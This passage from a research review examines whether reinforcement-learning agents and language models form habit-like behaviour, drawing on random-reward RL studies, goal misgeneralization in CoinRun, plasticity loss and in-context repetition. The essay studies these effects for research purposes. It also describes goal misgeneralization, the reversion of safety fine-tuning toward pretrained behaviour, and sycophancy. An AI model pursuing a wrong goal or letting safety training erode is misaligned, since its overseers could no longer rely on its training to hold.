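In the discussion of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a reader objected that a better test might raise every model's score by the same amount, leaving the gain from training unchanged. The critics agreed that researchers should ideally test all the models in the same way. Shao and colleagues' experiments with three prompts are a partial answer to this objection. The starting scores were 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but training with each prompt led to similar final scores.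 The gain was therefore smaller with the better prompts, which suggests that prompting and training drew on much of the same ability.

A low starting score affects how to interpret the gain, but it does not explain why rewards assigned by coin toss would push a model toward answering in a better format. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* acknowledges that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", but still attributes them to clipping.

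### Stronger models and chance rewards

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. If n of 16 answers are right and the grading is perfect, the right answers receive a total advantage of n(1 − n/16) before dividing by the standard deviation. This total is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues define the damage from random rewards as how much of this total they remove. The variance of the damage is 1 with eight right answers and 0.44 with 14, so training should be smoother for a model that is usually right.

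However, the average damage is also n(1 − n/16), equal to the total that perfect grading would have provided, so the average push toward right answers is zero whatever the model's strength. The calculation is symmetric, so a model with two right answers out of 16 gets the same figures as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that wrong answers earning rewards account for a smaller share of the damage in stronger models. This may help explain which models are stable, but not why any of them improve.

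Their experiments do suggest that a model's strength matters. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its updates became too large and performance collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on harder problems, fluctuated in accuracy without improving much, while a stronger 32-billion-parameter model improved on the same problems. *Mirage or Method?* also concludes that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the pretrained model can already do the task.

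### The same answers, two different models

A strong model differs from a weak one both in the answers it writes and in how it responds to training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated these two differences. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, during mid-training, which uses more carefully selected data. Each version wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers once, then trained both versions on both sets, so the two versions saw the same answers with the same rewards.

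The table summarizes 16 runs for each combination, each with 500 updates.

| Who wrote the answers | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

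The later version gained more on average with either set of answers. The number of wrong answers that earned a reward by chance can't explain this, because it was the same for both. The quality of the answers probably also matters, since both versions gained more from the later version's answers.

The best runs look much more dramatic than the means. In the second row, one lucky run gained 66.5 of the roughly 72 points that all 16 runs gained together, so the other 15 averaged only about 0.4 points. In the last row, the runs other than the best still gained almost 12 points on average, which is better evidence of a general effect. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, so it brings back the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude.

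Mao and colleagues prove that the rewards contain no information about the right answers if the training program never uses those answers, because replacing them all with different ones would not change how training goes. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts and the training procedure. They call what a model can attain this way its reachability, defined as the best expected performance that a permitted kind of training can produce within a fixed budget.

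The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Even without a problem to solve, the instruction may prompt the model to write the kind of reasoning that random updates can then strengthen. The 68.5% is again from the best run, so it shows that such a gain is possible, not that it is typical.

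The effect of random rewards also changed over the course of a model's earlier training. Near the beginning of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped OLMo-2 much. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. Early in mid-training, the mean gain from random rewards reached 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended with accuracy between 59.0% and 77.5%. That gain did not last through mid-training. Across 12 versions of the model from this stage, the mean change for each version ranged from -11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 for only three.

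These results are the best evidence that the effect does not require leaked questions, since the problems were new. They also show that the starting model affects what training with random rewards can bring out. But reachability describes this difference without explaining it, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just be learning to produce correct answers more reliably. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of random-reward gains as an open question. They note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the field has relied heavily on a model family that seems unusually responsive.

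### Amplification without a habit system

The rise in Python code is the clearest case of random rewards amplifying an existing tendency, because Shao and colleagues measured the behavior itself. Accuracy is a less direct measure. It would fall if training amplified a bad way of reasoning, and a rise would not prove that training had amplified anything.

Even when GRPO amplifies a behavior, it works differently from the habit rule, which strengthens every action taken. When a fair coin sets the rewards, GRPO weakens the model's answers about as often as it strengthens them. Clipping can consistently push the model toward likely outputs, but the push depends on how far a token's probability has moved since the model wrote the answer. With only one update per batch, the probabilities have not yet moved, so clipping has no effect however often the model repeats a behavior, while the habit rule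 would keep strengthening it.

Chance can also make a behavior stable. When rewards are random, a run of lucky rewards can make one way of answering more common, much as a streak of left presses can settle a simulated rat on the left lever. This would explain why identical training setups sometimes produce very different results. But chance alone does not favor the model's old behavior on average.

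Random rewards also show that reward can set the direction of each update (sense 1) without setting the overall direction of training. The coin determines which answers an update strengthens, but any consistent change over the whole run has to come from something else.

The amplified behavior eventually declined under a reward that carried information. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the share of Qwen's answers with code rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model became more accurate without code.

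## Whether old behavior persists after the reward changes

Shao and colleagues trained each model on one kind of reward throughout, whereas psychologists test for habits by changing what an action is worth. Researchers can run this kind of test on AI systems, but how to interpret the result depends on whether and how the system receives information about the change.

### Devaluation tests for AI systems

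Suppose a language model has learned to call tool A instead of tool B for a certain request, because only A earned a reward. The developer then changes the reward so that only B earns it.

If the developer has frozen the model's weights and the prompt does not mention the change in reward, the model will keep calling A. This is not evidence of a habit, because even a model that chose actions only for their reward would do the same if it never received the new reward.

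If training continues under the new reward, a habit-like result would be that a model with more practice at calling A switches away from A more slowly than an otherwise identical model. Both models would have to start with the same probability of calling A, because policy gradient training strengthens rare actions slowly, whatever made them rare.

The developer could also freeze the weights and state in the prompt that A's results are now worthless. This is the closest equivalent to outcome devaluation, since it gives the model new information without new practice. The result would look like a habit if the model could report that A was worthless but still called it, and this happened only after long training.

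Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, adapt devaluation experiments on people to machines. They propose training two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, to respond to cues for rewards. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that it has lost its value or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test the agent without feedback.

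If extensive repetition builds habits, only the copy with long training should keep responding after the reward changes. It should still encode which response earns which outcome, and disabling the internal pathway from cue to response should make it stop. If the persistence instead comes from weak goal-directed control, both copies should persist about equally and encode less about the outcomes, and disabling the pathway should not stop them.

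Nobody has yet reported running this experiment. A language model might reproduce the expected pattern from text about habits in its training data, even without forming a habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely most on disabling the pathway, which is possible only if researchers can distinguish the agent's habit components from its goal-directed ones. Long training may also fail to create a habit, as it did in five attempts with healthy people that Schulz and Scheuber cite.

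According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an agent that merely stores predictions of where its actions lead can adapt when only the reward changes. An agent that stops responding after such a change therefore isn't necessarily planning ahead.

### Frozen policies that run past the coin

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent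 with the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small gap may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards.

The coin had moved, but the reward rule had not changed. The training goal was ambiguous because an agent that ran to the end earned exactly as much during training as one that aimed for the coin. That ambiguity could explain why the agent ran right, although the behavior looks like a habit.

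Langosco and colleagues tested this explanation by placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results. The coin was still at the right-hand end of almost every level, so the agent practiced running right nearly as much, yet it learned to go for the coin. Ambiguity therefore explains the original result better than repetition does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

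The reward that corrects such a mistake can be very small. A policy that ignored the coin in that 2% of levels but ran into it by accident 55% of the time would lose only about 0.9% of the total reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies this as a cause of misgeneralization, because a policy with the wrong goal is almost optimal when the situations that expose it are rare. Training agents to minimize their worst expected shortfall from the best possible reward made misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it.

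Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. The agents relied on position until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was not always in the corner. Ambiguity explains this result less well, but going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese.

### Training under a new goal

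In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the reward and kept training. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. After three million steps, 96 of the 108 agents trained for another three million, usually with a different object as the goal.

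Reward often dropped when the goal switched and then recovered quickly, so the agents' behavior followed the new reward. But when the researchers put two objects in each maze, the agents still favored features of their first goal. One agent that had learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

The old preference persisted partly because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so an attraction to blue diamonds never reduced the agent's reward. This outcome resembles the habit rule based on tail dopamine, under which practicing a new action leaves the old one intact. In the mazes, though, the old preference never had to survive a conflict with the new reward.

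Early learning could also block later learning. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Because the first agent already approached red objects, it could earn the new reward without learning much about the shape.

Brown and Young could reproduce much of this with a simple model in which repeating an action does not in itself strengthen it. The model is partly inspired by psychological theories of associative learning, and policy gradient updates based on reward and an entropy bonus change the value of each feature. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on how they counted mazes where the agent reached neither object.

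Language models can also become less likely to change a failed choice after reinforcement learning. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch on puzzle games played by an ideal player that revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At first, the models changed their choice after a failure about as often as that player did. Reinforcement learning made them more decisive, and when successful switches were rare, it strengthened their original preference. Near the boundary between keeping that preference and learning to switch, a run learned to switch either for every rule in the game or for none.

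Too little exploration explains well why some runs fail to learn the switch. The researchers used the untrained model to estimate how many groups of answers would contain a useful success, and from this they could predict how often a run would learn to switch. With four to eight times as much training, models learned a switch they had previously missed. If a run contains 0.8 such groups on average, and they occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 45%. That chance falls to about 4% with four times as much training and 0.2% with eight times as much.

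Even when a model explores enough to find successful answers, it may fail to learn from them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes difficult training examples on which a model keeps earning some reward but never improves. An old behavior may therefore outlast a change of reward because the model has general difficulty learning the replacement.

### Early experience and lost plasticity

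Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that early training can do lasting damage. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an actor-critic method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. In one version, they updated the networks 100,000 times on the first 100 data points before continuing normally. The robot's performance had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

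A second experiment suggests that too little exploration was not the cause. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When the researchers gave its stored data to a new agent with fresh networks, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the data also raised this method's average score across a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. Both averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results.

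Nikishin and colleagues compare the agent to a guitarist who keeps falling back on a bad technique, and they take the name "primacy bias" from psychology. But the reward never changed in their experiments. The researchers increased the number of updates on the same data, and each update depended on reward. The results show that early experience can become entrenched, but they do not show that performing an action entrenches it.

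Researchers have since looked for more specific causes. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a move away from explanations based on early overfitting. Newer explanations include dead neurons, which no longer respond to any input, and weights that have grown too large. Another possible cause is that a network's internal features become redundant.

These problems are part of a broader loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things. This loss can occur without rewards or actions. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe losses in networks that learned thousands of image classification tasks one after another.

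Language models can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests of models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models trained on a series of languages, and the researchers measured how well they could then learn Vietnamese. This ability eventually deteriorated at every model size. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline began. Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so the loss does not require a change of task.

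A habit should make one old action hard to replace without affecting unrelated learning. Loss of plasticity slows learning more generally, so training on an unrelated task can help tell the two apart.

The distinction is less clear in the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models with too much supervised fine-tuning often improved little during reinforcement learning, and attributed this to lost plasticity. However, these models were also overconfident, which leaves alternative replies with tiny probabilities. That would slow reinforcement learning even in a network that could still learn normally.

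### Reversion toward pretraining

Some of the most deeply established behavior in a language model comes from pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later training changes this behavior less permanently than it seems to. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on replies from later ones (forward) and later versions on replies from earlier ones (backward). Going backward was easier in all 27 comparisons, judging by its lower training loss. For one model the losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but in the closest comparison they were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

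This is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining, because the two directions use different replies. The earlier versions may write more predictable text, which would give a lower loss for any model trained on it.

The second experiment is more relevant to entrenchment. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behavior, such as safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of desirable behavior started out better, but they deteriorated faster before leveling off and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

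Ji and colleagues explain this by dataset size. In their theory, a model behaves like a compressed record of all its training data, and training on a small new dataset disturbs the record of a small earlier dataset much more than the record of a large one. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so its effects last longer.

A simpler mechanism explains part of the result. If a well-trained model gives an undesirable reply a probability of 0.01, imitating that reply raises its logit by 0.99 per unit step. At a probability of 0.5, the increase is only 0.5. Models trained more on desirable replies therefore get larger updates at first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly links reversion to the examples that differ most from the model's predictions. The larger updates account for the faster decline, but not for why these models ended up worse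 than the others.

These results also fit the comparison with habits only in part. The behavior with the most training lasted longest, as expected if practice entrenches it. But within fine-tuning, more practice at the desirable behavior made it less durable. All of this training was imitation, mostly of text the model had not written, so the results can't separate the effects of reward from the effects of the model repeating its own actions.

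Reward-based training may preserve even more of what a model learned earlier. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity behind repetitive text and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the patterns of activity associated with these behaviors. Reward-based training changed the behavior but mostly kept the patterns, altering how often the model entered them or how strongly they affected its output. An old behavior could therefore stop appearing while much of the pattern behind it remains. That would make its return plausible, but wouldn't show that it returns more easily.

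### Repetition within a conversation

A language model can also repeat itself because its earlier actions are in the prompt. This is different from learning a habit, because no weights change. Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking for this by starting a new conversation, which removes the effect of the earlier text but not the effect of training.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied repetition in a game where a model chooses among ten buttons with different average rewards. They gave Google's Gemma2 models a history of random choices and repeated the last one up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button in the history 96% of the time, even when its average reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time.

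The larger model instead explored too little. When it played the game itself, it favored the best button it had found so far and tried only about 65% of the buttons in 50 turns. Both models might appear to repeat a poor choice, but only the small one would be copying. Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying comes from supervised pretraining. Reinforcement learning reduced the copying but did not remove it.

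Changing the reward during a conversation produces similarly ambiguous results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the experimenters swapped the rates after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it chose the first option every time. A model that never tries the second option gets no evidence that it has improved, so sticking with the first need not be a habit. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the rewarded option switched in a regular pattern and none of the models tested recognized it, but those models are now old.

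Repetition after an explicit failure is harder to attribute to missing information. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call and its error message. The record made the models more likely to write the same call again. The failed call's average probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

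To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The call's mere presence in the text accounted for 83% of the increase. Shorter or more detailed error messages made no clear difference, but repeating the call inside the message made another attempt more likely, as did further failures of the same call.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks with different ways of handling failed calls.

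| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the text | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The software deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| The call stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
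| A description replaces the call and the software blocks repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed call made the model repeat it much more often. The policy was frozen and always chose the most likely next token, so restoring the earlier text led it to make the same mistake again. Copying can't explain this, because the failed call was no longer in the text.

The instruction did not reliably reduce repetition, although the model solved more tasks with it. Blocking repeats prevented most loops but did not help the model solve more tasks, so repetition was not its only problem.

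This copying resembles Thorndike's law of exercise more closely than any other language model behavior described so far, since even a neutral record of an action makes the action more likely. Gumaan does not make that comparison. But the effect lasts only as long as the record stays in the text. In SmolLM2, the only model family Gumaan tested at more than one size, copying was weaker in the larger models. The experiments do not establish whether copying affects the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

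### An experiment to isolate repetition

None of these studies varied how often a model had performed an action while keeping everything else the same. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) comes close by fine-tuning models to make a target behavior more or less likely before reinforcement learning. But this changes the behavior's starting probability along with the amount of practice, and the starting probability alone affects how quickly a model learns.

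A better design would keep the probability fixed while practice accumulates. It could use the two tools from the earlier example:

1. Fine-tune a model to call tool A 90% of the time and tool B 10% of the time, and save this version as the reference policy.
2. Make two identical copies. Train one for 1,000 updates on requests for these tools. Train the other for 100 updates on the same requests and 900 on unrelated ones. Every call earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whichever tool the model chooses.
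3. Use a KL penalty to hold each copy near the reference, and check that both still call A about 90% of the time.
4. Remove the penalty, reward only B, and count the updates each copy needs before it calls B half the time.

The rewards are equal on average, so they don't train either copy to prefer A. The KL penalty counteracts random drift. Making only one update per batch would also prevent clipping from biasing updates toward the more likely tool.

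If only reward and current probabilities matter, both copies should switch at the same speed. Like the robot with the two bins, an idealized policy would need eight exact gradient steps to switch, no matter how often it had called A before.

The copies could differ in habit strength even if their behavior looked the same. Suppose this hidden strength starts at 0.5 and follows the 2019 habit rule with a learning rate of 0.01, and each update counts as one choice. If another controller keeps the model calling A 90% of the time, the average habit strength is about 0.75 after 100 updates and 0.90 after 1,000. The copy with more practice should take longer to switch.

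The reversal stage also has to rule out other explanations. Giving both copies the same number of trials with each tool, and correcting the updates for this equal allocation, would remove differences in exploration. Starting every trial in a new conversation would prevent copying from earlier trials. Random tool names and varied requests would make it unlikely that the model had learned some other goal that happened to favor A. Both copies should also learn an unrelated task, because a copy that is slow to learn that task too has probably lost plasticity.

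The unrelated training in step 2 needs the same random rewards because copies that differed in their control over rewards might learn at different speeds for that reason alone. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical models that received the same rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its own answers. That model later learned a new task faster, in all sixteen pairs according to Schulz and Scheuber.

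Before reversing the reward, researchers could also freeze both copies' weights and tell them in the prompt that A no longer works. This would show whether extra practice makes a model less responsive to what it is told. Finding no difference between the copies in this test or the retraining test would be convincing only if the tests could detect a habit, so researchers should first try both on a small agent with the habit rule built in.
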